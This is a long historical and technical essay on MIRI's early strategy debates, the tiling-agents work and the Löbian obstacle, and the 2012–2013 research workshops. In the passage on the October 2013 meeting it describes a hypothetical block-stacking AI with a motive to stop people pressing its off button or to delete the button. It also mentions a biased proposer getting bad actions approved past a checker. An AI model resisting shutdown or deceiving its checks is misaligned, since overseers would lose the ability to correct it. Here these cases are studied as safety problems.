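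Muehlhauser had other reasons, which he had left out of the April post. He thought technical problems attracted the ablest young people, some of whom would later turn to strategy. Christiano, for example, had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written a paper on quantum money before he was 20. He became interested in AI safety through a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI, then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman. Muehlhauser now considered him one of the most useful strategists in the field.

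Muehlhauser also hoped that the technical work would answer strategic questions, such as how much harder a Friendly AI would be to build than any other advanced AI, how many people could usefully work on it at once, and how much of the work they could safely publish. He compared this to starting a company, where the founders should plan for a while and then build something, because they learn things from building that they would not learn from more planning.

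According to the transcript of a meeting that October, which MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky thought civilization was not dealing with the problem and did not expect this to change, so he concluded that the institute should "just go do it". He doubted that the institute could approach an AI project 30 years later with results that would make its system safe. He thought the project would have to care about safety from the beginning, though it did not have to be in "MIRI's basement".

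### Wei Dai's objections

Dai had seen an earlier version of the strategy when Muehlhauser asked for his comments during the planning. He shared the institute's fears about AI but thought it had chosen the wrong work.

Dai argued that the institute should be drawing people into strategy, where talented people were scarce and he saw no harm in attracting more. He found it fairly easy to write down strategic ideas, and other Less Wrong members liked the results. But the institute's most important arguments were in the heads of Yudkowsky and Shulman, where nobody outside could check them or build on them. Dai thought it was crazy if only two or three people had thought deeply about how to make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

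Muehlhauser agreed that this was the situation and said he had been trying to change it since he arrived in 2011. He said that paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster, and that interviewing them and writing up the notes had mostly failed when he paid others to do it instead of doing it himself. He added that most of the institute's publications were about strategy and that it had paid Shulman's salary for years. He also thought newcomers would mostly rediscover what the insiders knew. Dai replied that the newcomers' work would still be useful because the public could read it, and that Muehlhauser was wrongly discouraging people who only needed to catch up with what was already public.

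They were partly arguing about different things. In April, Muehlhauser had said that more expository research, his term for writing up existing ideas, was of doubtful value. Dai pointed out the contradiction. Muehlhauser then changed the post to say he had meant exposition "of the kind we can easily purchase", the basic introductions that 20 or more people could write. He also agreed to lower his standards and post some quick thoughts on one strategic question, to see whether they would start a useful discussion. He soon judged the experiment a failure, though at least one reader had found the post useful.

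Dai's more serious worry was that Friendly AI research might do harm. Much of the knowledge needed to build a safe AI also helps in building an unsafe one. The institute intended to publish only what seemed safe, but Dai doubted that anyone could tell in advance what was safe. Mathematicians who came for the puzzles might move on to problems that advanced AI in general, and their papers would attract others who had no interest in safety. He asked how the institute would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was dangerous.

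Muehlhauser asked Dai whether he would prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40. Dai was not sure, because an AI with no interest in people might simply destroy them, while one whose goals were close to humane but wrong in some crucial respect might keep them alive and make them suffer. Muehlhauser said he had come to accept this point. Unlike Dai, he thought trying to solve the technical problems was the best way to find out how likely such a near miss was. He conceded that the work had taught the institute very little about strategy so far, because it had only just begun. He did not directly answer the question about stopping, and suggested that they discuss it with Yudkowsky when Dai came to Berkeley.

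Dai also doubted that any team could be trusted with the final step. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), he asked how rational such a team was likely to be, and whether that was enough for the benefits to exceed the risks. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (August 2013), he judged from past attempts to solve philosophical problems that a team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all the varied questions a Friendly AI raises. He asked readers why this team might be an exception.

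Muehlhauser replied that he too expected the problem to need enormous resources, including far more careful checking of philosophical arguments than philosophy departments do. He did not believe that even Yudkowsky was confident enough to go ahead against mounting evidence that an attempt would end badly. His reply offers some reassurance about the intentions of the people involved, but Dai was asking about their judgment, which Karnofsky had also questioned.

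### Karnofsky's higher bar

Karnofsky recommended against donating to the institute, but that did not mean he wanted it to vanish. In his May 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he allowed that the case for giving it some money was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. He wanted a clearer idea of its purpose. In July he wrote that it might be trying to build a Friendly AI, to develop a theory of safe goals that another team could use, or to do whatever would reduce the risks from AI. He asked for a more impressive team when the mission was broad, because an institute with a narrow purpose could promise particular results and compare itself with others doing the same work.

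Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky answered that Karnofsky had misunderstood the kind of experts they wanted. They said the team would study every approach to making AI safe, rather than work blindly on one design, and learn which research was likely to remain relevant. This answered the complaint that the institute was betting on a single scenario, but it also committed the institute to the broadest mission Karnofsky had described, which he held to the highest standard.

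The 2013 strategy made the institute's work a little easier for outsiders to judge, because they can check a theorem more easily than a forecast. But the strategy narrowed only that year's program and left the mission unchanged. A good theorem in logic would show that the institute could do logic, without showing that it could achieve its mission.

### The meeting of October 2013

Karnofsky invited the institute to a discussion on 27 October 2013 because he and two friends kept telling each other that its strategy was bad, without really knowing what it was. The friends were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky represented the institute. The summary that MIRI (2014) published in January lists twelve disagreements. Steinhardt wrote the first draft,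 Yudkowsky thought it misrepresented him and supplied his own wording, and everyone approved the final version. The summary is therefore more reliable on what each side believed than on which side argued better.

Much of the discussion concerned whether designers must build safety in from the start. Yudkowsky thought so, at least for the parts of an AI that set its policy or change its own code, where one mistake could permanently alter its goals. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design quite differently from a program that merely has to work. Steinhardt thought the answer depended on how much safety research people did, because more research would let them add its results later in development. He said that building safety in from the start would take less research but much more outreach to persuade the builders.

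A serious difficulty for the strategy was that the institute believed safety had to come first but was cutting back the outreach that might have persuaded others. Its position made most sense if a project that already cared enough about safety, either its own or a friendly one, built the AI. But Muehlhauser had said that he did not count on the institute building it.

They also disagreed about which kind of mathematics mattered. Steinhardt thought that methods based on logic were unlikely to work for human-level AI, and that statistical methods could be robust without strong assumptions. Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions it covered. If a thousand items from a barrel have been good, the next one from the same barrel will probably be good too. But a superintelligent system would face circumstances unlike any in its tests, which would be like drawing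 from a different barrel. Later in the conversation he said that neural networks had lost, and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from data. Yudkowsky's point about changed circumstances applies to any type of system, and it remains a difficulty for anyone who tests one.

Steinhardt and Karnofsky wanted the institute to talk to a different audience. Steinhardt was not convinced that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem, and Karnofsky thought the institute should spend more time with people who worked on AI. Karnofsky also believed that Friendly AI was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He thought it had to become an academic field "like string theory", and that researchers should leave many of its hardest questions until they had better AI tools.

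Yudkowsky replied that by then there might not be enough time. He would have liked a whole field to exist, but he thought that by the time everybody knew how to build a Friendly AI, somebody would have known how to build an ordinary one for at least five years. He also feared that academics would not attack their own proposals the way computer security experts do. Karnofsky and Steinhardt thought academics lacked this habit only because few people yet took the subject seriously, and that they would develop it as the field grew. Neither side could offer much evidence. Amodei observed that Yudkowsky took all his examples of other people's poor thinking from Friendly AI, the one subject whose importance was in dispute.

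Muehlhauser was puzzled, because he considered engaging academia a large part of his daily work. He thought the real questions were which academics to approach and how much of the work anyone could safely do in public. Karnofsky thought people usually became careful once they recognized a technology as dangerous, and Amodei pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously. Yudkowsky expected governments to understand asteroids and engineered diseases but not AI. He was pessimistic partly because, by his account, the Foresight Institute had tried and failed to engage academics on nanotechnology.

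Finally, they disagreed about how to present a problem. Amodei thought a good explanation in English was enough, because academics know how to turn a question into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought the institute had to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else would take it up. That was why he valued the Löbian obstacle so highly, even though he granted it might never arise in a real AI. Steinhardt conceded that Yudkowsky's approach would get more engagement, since the institute would in effect be giving away nearly finished papers.

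They then tried it out, more or less by accident, on one of Yudkowsky's open problems. An AI whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible will build a lower stack if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the off button, or to remove the button from its own code. The problem is to design an AI that pursues its goal and leaves the button alone. Steinhardt first proposed a program that checks an input every thousand instructions and stops if it reads a one. Yudkowsky answered that this check was a property of the machine, and that the AI running on it would build another machine without the check as soon as it could.

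After several more attempts, Steinhardt understood what Yudkowsky wanted. He thought the hard version was important but that other problems came first, such as describing an AI that reasons sensibly about an environment that includes the AI itself. A well-informed and willing computer scientist had needed quite a few tries to grasp the problem from a description in English, which supports Yudkowsky. But Steinhardt did grasp it within a single conversation, and he immediately began to say what should come before it, roughly as Amodei had predicted.

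Steinhardt and Muehlhauser talked again in January 2014, and MIRI (2014) summarized the conversation. Steinhardt now thought that the institute's main trouble with other researchers came from its culture and way of talking, more than from the number of steps in its argument. He would have started with the harm that badly engineered software already does, and pointed out that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems and will need to keep those systems' errors within acceptable limits. Muehlhauser had written a draft along those lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but he said that some people were not excited about presenting the problem that way.

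## The open problems the institute published

The Singularity Institute promised in its 2011 fundraising appeals to produce a document on open problems in Friendly AI, so that outside researchers could see what they might work on. The few problems that Muehlhauser named in his December video still lacked a full technical explanation.

In 2013 the institute published a series called Open Problems in Friendly AI, in which each publication covered one problem at length. The first was presumably *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report by Yudkowsky that MIRI released on 29 April. He posted the second, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, on Less Wrong on 6 June. It was a draft of about 20,000 words for readers with a strong mathematical background, and he warned that nobody had reviewed it. The institute came closest to the promised list in its later research agenda, *Agent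 Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in which Soares and Fallenstein sorted the problems under headings such as decision theory, logical uncertainty and the specification of values.

### How fast an intelligence explosion would go

Yudkowsky (2013) posed a problem in strategy in the April report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what happens when an AI uses its gains in ability to gain more ability, and he called the yield of each round the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If each gain leads to another half as large, the gains add up to no more than twice the first one, and progress fizzles out. If each gain leads to another that is a tenth larger, the total grows without limit.

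People who disagreed about this cited the same facts, such as human evolution, the steady improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs, but drew opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky had debated it with the economist Robin Hanson some years before, and he offered the report as a shorter and more coherent successor to that debate. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it assumed and say which other curves the historical record ruled out.

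Yudkowsky gave human brain size as an example. He thought it was a mistake to infer how much intelligence a given amount of brain produces by comparing the growth of our ancestors' brains with the growth of their intelligence. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges it only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. The continued growth of brains suggests that extra tissue was becoming more worthwhile, probably because the wiring was improving at the same time, so the gain in intelligence did not come from size alone.

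He hoped that economists would take the problem up, and MIRI ran a small technical mailing list for them. The report mostly clarified the question and left the answer to others. Thirteen years later, researchers still had few good measurements. A 2026 survey of self-improving AI, *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, identifies measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the least-studied part of the field.

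### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote the June draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, with refinements from Barasz and Christiano. It is about how an AI that rewrites itself could keep the same goal through every rewrite. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with the same goal, so that the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that acts only on proof, and found that a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 was an obstacle to tiling.

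A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to represent formulas and proofs as numbers, so a system strong enough for arithmetic can also express statements about its own proofs. If T is such a system, T ⊢ X means that T proves the statement X, and □X is the statement, in the language of arithmetic, that a proof of X in T exists.

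Mathematicians who use T normally assume that whatever it proves is true, which in symbols is □X → X. Löb's theorem limits how far T itself can prove this:

If T ⊢ (□X → X), then T ⊢ X.

T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only for statements X that it can prove anyway. If T could prove this for every X, it could prove it for the false statement 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. So a system can prove that all its own theorems are true only if it proves falsehoods along with truths, which makes it useless.

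The proof is short. Assume that T ⊢ (□X → X).

1. Gödel's method allows a sentence S that T can show to be equivalent to "if T proves S, then X".
2. Suppose that T proves S. Then T also proves that it proves S, because it can check the proof. Together with what S states, this gives a proof of X. T can formalize this whole argument, so T ⊢ (□S → □X).
3. By the assumption, □X gives X, so T ⊢ (□S → X).
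4. This is exactly what S states, so T ⊢ S.
5. T can check that proof too, so T ⊢ □S, and step 3 then gives T ⊢ X.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot approve its successor

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a reservoir, and its goal G is that water never comes over the dam. It takes an action b only after proving in T that b achieves G, written T ⊢ (b → G). This works well enough for opening a gate.

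Now the agent considers replacing itself with a faster program that has the same goal, proof system and rule. Building the program is an action, so the agent needs a proof that building it will keep the water behind the dam. If the agent could predict every gate the new program would open, it could check the actions one at a time. But it cannot predict them all if the new program is better at the job, just as a chess player cannot predict every move of a stronger player without being equally strong. An agent therefore has to approve its successor from general facts about how the successor decides, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vinge.

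The agent can try the following argument:

- The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b meets the goal. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
- If T proves that b meets the goal, then b really does meet the goal.
- So whatever the successor does will meet the goal.

The middle line is □(b → G) → (b → G). By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe itself. For all other actions the argument fails, so the agent must refuse to build a successor that follows its own rule, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

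The obstacle rules out every change that leaves the successor any real decisions to make. This is worse than some safe changes having no proof of safety, which a designer could live with by allowing only the changes that do. A designer could also add a special permission to build any program with the same rule, but the agent would have no reason to think such programs safe and could never use the permission to improve the rule.

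### Trust that runs out

The obvious way around Löb's theorem is for the agent to use a stronger system than its successor. An agent "trusts" a system here if it can prove that the system's theorems are true. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with an added axiom, for every statement X, that if T₀ proves X then X is true. The theorem allows this because the new axioms are about T₀, not T₁. T₂ is T₁ with the same kind of axioms about T₁, and T₃ is built from T₂ in the same way.

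| Agent | Proof system | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A₃ | T₃ | A₂ |
| A₂ | T₂ | A₁ |
| A₁ | T₁ | A₀ |
| A₀ | T₀ | none |

A₃ can now complete the argument that failed before. A₂ opens a gate only if T₂ proves that this is safe, and T₃ proves that the theorems of T₂ are true, so A₃ can conclude that any gate A₂ opens will be safe to open. The same argument covers A₂ building A₁, since A₂ also needs a proof for that. But each generation uses up one level. A₀, the third successor, can still work the gates, but it cannot approve any program that relies on proofs in Peano arithmetic.

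The agent could start with a trillion levels instead of three, since a short formula can define a very tall tower. It would then take much longer to run out of levels, but a machine meant to improve itself would still have to make each successor slightly weaker in logic than its predecessor, and it could never trust one as strong as itself.

### The partial remedies

The tiling paper gives two ways to keep the series going forever. One is to arrange the systems in levels that descend without end, so that each system proves the theorems of the next one true and none has to do this for its own theorems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed such a series, and it is consistent, meaning that no system in it proves a contradiction. But Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the systems are unsound, because they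 prove some false statements about the whole numbers.

The other remedy, parametric polymorphism, takes its name from a programming technique in which one routine works for any type of data. The paper's version adds to the proof system a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. The agent may then trust its own system in a weaker sense, concluding that if the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than zero, the statement is true of κ − 1.

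In the reservoir example, the agent acts only on proof that the water will stay behind the dam for the next κ days. Suppose its successor takes over tomorrow and uses the same system and rule. Before taking any action, the successor will have proved that the dam is safe for κ days from tomorrow. The agent can trust that proof only for the first κ − 1 of those days, but together with today they make κ days, so the agent has the proof it needs to approve the successor. The successor therefore doesn't need a weaker system than the agent's, and because κ could be any number, the agent's proofs hold for any length of time.

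This is ingenious and suits goals of avoiding something, but it works less well when the agent has to bring something about at an unspecified time. An agent that must prove it will reach its goal within κ days, whatever κ may be, has to allow for κ being zero, so it must act at once even when waiting would be sensible.

Both remedies also assume that the agent relies on proofs. The paper extends them to environments that are partly unknown but deterministic, and offers what its abstract calls a "very crude extension" to probabilities. Yudkowsky thought the deeper problems began with probabilities. A valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, so one part of a program can propose actions with proofs attached and another part can just check the proofs, however biased the first part is. But further evidence can lower a probability, so a biased proposer could get a bad action approved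 by presenting only the evidence in its favor.

The paper also leaves open a problem about agents with limited time, which cannot compare every possible action to find the best. If such an agent accepts anything good enough, it may settle for a successor much worse than the one it could have built. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that a program replace itself once it finds a proof that the replacement would do better, but Yudkowsky thought this left too much unspecified.

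Outsiders also began to work on the problem, as MIRI had hoped when it chose mathematics. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Weaver used a different logical tool, adding to the proof system a notion of when it is legitimate to assert a statement. This let him handle cases where one agent has to accept another's judgment that a particular action is allowed. Self-modification was harder, because the agent has to accept in advance every such judgment its successor will make. Weaver suggested letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine might mean limiting which parts of its own code it could rewrite.

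### The procrastination paradox

In December 2013 MIRI held a workshop whose participants wrote up their results in short notes. One of these, *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013), shows that the flaw in the endless series was unavoidable.

In one thought experiment, there is an unending line of machines, one for each day, whose goal is for a button to be pressed at some time. Each machine can press the button or leave it to the next. Each acts only on proof that the button will be pressed, and each trusts the proof system of the machine after it. The first machine reasons that the second will act only on such a proof, so the button will be pressed whether or not the first presses it. It therefore leaves the button to the second, which reasons the same way about the third, and so on. The button is never pressed, even though every machine has a proof that it will be.

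Yudkowsky credits Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong with the general result that in any infinite series of systems extending Peano arithmetic, where each proves the soundness of the next, every system has only nonstandard models. A model of a set of axioms is a collection of objects for which the axioms are true. Nonstandard models of arithmetic contain the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra "numbers" larger than all of these. In such a model, the machines' theorem that the button is pressed on some day can be true even if the button is never pressed on any ordinarily numbered day, because the day may be one of the extra numbers.

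A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traced the mistake to an induction with no base case. Each machine shows that the next will succeed if a later one does, but there is no proof that any of them does. This can happen only if the line of machines is endless. If the universe is finite, or the first machine gives its successors a countdown that must reach zero, one of the machines will press the button.

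Others asked why anyone should worry about a fault that appears only in infinite cases. One answer was that a person sees at once that someone must press the button on a definite day, so a formal system that allows endless delay fails to capture part of ordinary reasoning. The objection still has some force, because a goal that loses value with each day's delay would probably remove the incentive to delay.

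Participants at the workshop found a way to save part of the idea. Fallenstein described a construction, worked out with Christiano, of an endless series of sound systems in which each proves only that the next is consistent. This is a weaker kind of trust, but it is enough for some purposes. Suppose a consistent system proves that a certain checkable event will never happen. If the event did happen, the system could verify it by simple arithmetic and would then contradict itself, so the proof must be right. Consistency is therefore enough for a machine that must prevent overflows, but it gives no such assurance about a machine that must get a button pressed.

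### Whether a real AI would meet the problem

The announcement of the draft drew 259 comments on Less Wrong. One reader was glad to see technical work at last, writing that a year earlier the institute had seemed to be spending its money on *Harry Potter* fan fiction. But many others asked what proofs had to do with AI.

Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and that logic describes most of the world badly. He started with proof because an AI that tests each change to its code statistically runs some risk of disaster every time, and the risks add up. If the risk is one in a thousand per change, the chance that something has gone wrong after a thousand changes is about 63 percent. If each change is instead proved safe from true axioms, the thousandth is no more dangerous than the first. He thought proof suited an AI's early changes to itself, because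 the inside of a computer chip is one of the few places where events are nearly deterministic.

His main defense was an analogy with chess. A computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by following every possible line to the end. This method is useless in practice and far from how Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but somebody who could not describe it would not understand chess well enough to build a practical program. In the same way, he argued, people who could not solve the simple problems in the paper must be very far from building a stable self-modifying AI. He admitted that nobody could be certain the analogy held. Chess had fixed and familiar rules before anyone wrote a program to play it, whereas in 2013 nobody knew what an advanced AI would look like.

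One commenter said he could model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its strategy according to which games it wins, and that neither model seemed less relevant than an agent that searches for proofs. He thought there were perhaps ten billion equally plausible models, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted. He advised MIRI to keep teaching rationality and building a community, and to leave the technical work until people could see what kind of AI was coming.

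Yudkowsky replied that he would be interested in a paper on how an economy could build another economy with the same underlying values. He claimed that the tiling paper gave people something definite to criticize. He compared it to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI is impossible to build, but its description had allowed people to state precisely what was wrong with it. For example, AIXI does not treat its own hardware as part of the world, so it would see no harm in dropping an anvil on itself. Yudkowsky would have considered it significant progress if someone had listed five important properties that his own design lacked.

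He also conceded that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would by definition have overcome the Löbian obstacle, perhaps as a side effect of solving something else, and that it was not obvious that working on the obstacle directly would bring Friendly AI closer. He still thought the effort was worthwhile because clear problems are rare, and because people learn more from an argument when they can find out whether the proof works.

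This defends the paper as a way to begin, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question, which was whether the paper was a good use of money compared with the alternatives. Events have supported the commenter's view about the kind of AI. Today's neural networks do not choose their actions by searching for proofs, and anybody who waited would have known more about what to study. But the commenter assumed there would be time to develop the safety work afterwards, which Yudkowsky disputed.

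Other readers doubted that an AI needed to modify itself at all. One suggested keeping its methods of thinking and deciding fixed and letting only its beliefs change. Another replied that the problem would remain even if the AI's program never changed. A sophisticated agent should be able to foresee that new evidence will change its beliefs and expect to make better decisions as a result, which requires trusting its own future reasoning. This seems to be the best reason for caring about the problem, since it applies to systems that have nothing to do with formal logic.

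Hibbard, one of the institute's research associates, made a more technical objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He saw the appeal of agents whose actions provably satisfy some condition, perhaps an ethical one, but argued that such an agent has to start with arbitrary assumptions about the probabilities of what its environment is like and how reliable its memory is. Its proofs about the world are therefore no more reliable than another agent's statistical calculations. Yudkowsky's remark about computer chips answers this only in part. A proof may show that a new program follows the same rules as the old one, but whether those rules keep a real reservoir from overflowing depends on the weather.

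### Work on the problem since 2013

Less Wrong's index of posts on *tiling agents* lists attempts at the problem from 2014, 2015 and 2018, including "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". The institute kept the subject in its later agenda under the name "Vingean reflection".

Some of the work has been on logic. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three properties of provability: T can prove that it has proved something, it can combine proofs, and it can prove in general that whatever is provable is provably provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that the standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same three properties, so they become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own knowledge. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the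 inconsistency.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats Löb's theorem as a possible weakness in advanced AI. Its example is an agent confronted with a proof that it will take a certain action. Suppose the agent searches for such proofs and acts on any it finds. Then its proof system can show that if such a proof exists, the agent will take the action. By Löb's theorem, the proof does exist, so the agent takes the action, however bad it is. An agent willing to defy the proof runs into a different paradox.

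The other approach is to give up proof. Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, and MIRI's workshops were exploring a related idea. But he did not show that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) made a start on this. In the paper's terms, one agent trusts another if it would not choose to change the other when given the chance, and an agent tiles if its earlier self trusts its later self.

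They studied updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in response to Yudkowsky's early work. An agent that follows it does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses its whole plan at once, covering every situation it could meet. Demski and colleagues assume that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it came to do it. Then every plan that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative that leads to the same behavior without it, so the agent never has a positive reason to modify itself.

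They did not find this very satisfying. An agent that settles everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict, so the result avoids the Vingean principle. The theory's original version is more realistic because the agent makes each decision separately, but those decisions can fail to fit together.

Demski and colleagues give an example in which someone offers the agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. It receives $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks it more than two-thirds likely that it presses red on the other turn, red has the higher expected payment, so it presses red, even though pressing green both times would pay more. An agent like this would have good reason to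 modify itself. Demski and colleagues could prove that the agent tiles only by assuming that such failures never happen. They admitted that it then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and not because of anything in the way it decides.

They describe their results as sketches and think such theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice. They also see uses for the theorems beyond Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's case of an AI building another AI. People have to decide when they can justifiably trust an AI's decisions. An AI that lets people correct it or shut it down has to trust those people in the same sense, because it must not want to interfere with their decisions.

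## The research workshops: format, cost and results

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their theory of self-modifying agents with other mathematicians at two research workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013. The institute had held six workshops by the end of 2013. The workshops produced most of its new mathematics and let it see who was good at the work before hiring anyone.

### The first workshop

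The first workshop opened on 11 November 2012 at the institute's headquarters in Berkeley. The participants were Yudkowsky; Herreshoff and Barasz, who both worked at Google; and Christiano, from the University of California, Berkeley. The Singularity Institute told supporters in December that the workshop had ended on 17 November, but MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) gives the 18th. Yudkowsky later wrote that the main result came a day after the workshop was supposed to end, which may explain the difference.

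Christiano arrived with an idea for a system that could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. The four spent the week looking for flaws in it. According to Yudkowsky, they proved that one version after another either could not work or would be no use to a self-modifying AI, until they found one they could not break. He thought that people who weren't looking for something a self-modifying AI could use would have stopped at the impossibility proofs. The four carried on because it seemed to them that a rational agent ought to be able to reason about itself somehow.

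The week suggested that the problem was tractable, but one workshop of four people could not show whether a team of three or ten would have done better.

A draft on truth and probability appeared the next March. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft on tiling agents, which the workshop had improved, followed in June. So the participants' estimate of one to three papers was about right, although they were judging their own work.

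The institute also hoped for a paper on set theory. The simplest rule for making sets, that any property defines one, leads to a paradox that Bertrand Russell found. If S is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, then S is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. In a theory that assigns probabilities to statements, the statement that S belongs to itself can have a probability of one half. MIRI told supporters that the resulting theory was powerful enough for ordinary mathematical reasoning, but Yudkowsky warned that same month that this part of the work could easily fail.

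### The workshops of 2013

MIRI held five workshops in 2013. It split the April workshop into two parts, 3–11 April and 12–24 April, and invited eight newcomers to join the original four participants for the first part. The other four workshops each lasted a week.

| Date | Place | People | Subject | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–17 or 18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | Reasoning about one's own probabilities | Draft on the definability of truth, an early probabilistic set theory, refinements to tiling agents |
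| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | Logic, probability and reflection | Three projects, including the paper on robust cooperation |
| July 2013 | Berkeley | — | Logical omniscience, self-reflective agents | Ideas that the December workshop developed |
| September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory | Extensions of the robust cooperation work, progress on updateless decision theory, new test problems |
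| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Logical omniscience, self-reflective agents | Ideas that the December workshop developed |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | Löbian obstacle, probabilistic logic | Seven technical reports |

Three of these workshops dealt with logical omniscience, the assumption in ordinary probability theory that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Real reasoners don't. For example, anyone who knows the definition of π could in principle work out its trillionth digit, but hardly anyone knows that digit. The participants wanted a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to statements whose truth a reasoner could work out but hasn't.

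The test problems from September were puzzles such as the "Ultimate Newcomb's Problem". In Newcomb's original problem, a very reliable predictor puts money in two boxes according to what it expects a player to do, and the player then chooses to take one box or both. Theories of rational choice give different answers, so researchers can use variations on the problem to compare them.

In April 2013 the institute expected later workshops to have four to eight people and cost about $5,000 each, or $625 to $1,250 a person. At that rate, the last three workshops of the year, with 35 places in total, would have cost $22,000 to $44,000, compared with $15,000 in the plan. The actual costs may have differed, since some people had to fly to or from Oxford, but even $44,000 would have been only about 6 percent of the institute's 2013 spending. The workshops were cheap mainly because most participants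 had jobs or university places elsewhere, so the institute did not have to pay their salaries.

The larger numbers made the workshops less useful as experiments. The institute had meant to try different sizes and structures, but the last three workshops all had 11 to 13 people and lasted a week. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) explains that results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so in December the participants wrote up their findings during the week and in the days just after it. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) came out on New Year's Eve, eleven days after the workshop ended. The reports included Yudkowsky's on the procrastination paradox, Fallenstein's on a descending series of theories, and one by a mathematician named Hahn on whether probabilities over mathematical statements allow scientific induction.

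The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November workshop, the first outside Berkeley. The institute described the subject to its readers in conventional mathematical terms, as mathematical logic, probability theory and their relation to AI.

### Truth and the liar's paradox

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz released a draft of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" on 22 March 2013. It offers a way round a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s.

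Write 'φ' for the number that stands for the sentence φ in Gödel's method. A truth predicate for the language would be a formula True such that, for every sentence φ,

True('φ') ⇔ φ.

Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic can define truth for that language. If there were such a formula, True, Gödel's method would give a sentence G equivalent to ¬True('G'), or in words, "this sentence is not true". G would then be true if and only if it was not true.

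MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the draft's account of the usual responses. One is to define truth for each language only in a richer language, but an AI that reasoned in any of these languages would have no notion of truth for its own sentences. Another is to say that sentences like G are neither true nor false, but then the language cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and many ordinary self-referential statements become undefined as well.

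Christiano and his co-authors gave sentences probabilities instead. They required the probabilities to be coherent, which means that they must come from some way of spreading a total weight of 1 over all the possible models of the language. The probability P(φ) is then the weight of the models in which φ is true. It follows that every logical truth has probability 1, every contradiction has probability 0, and

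P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

They then added a symbol to the language, also written P, to stand for the function P, so that sentences could mention probabilities, including their own. But coherence does not guarantee that the symbol matches the function. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* (2013), a reader's explanation of the paper, gives the example of a coherent function that assigns probability 1 to φ and probability 0 to the sentence "φ has probability 1".

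### The reflection condition

To rule this out, one would like the following condition to hold for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

a < P(φ) < b ⇔ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

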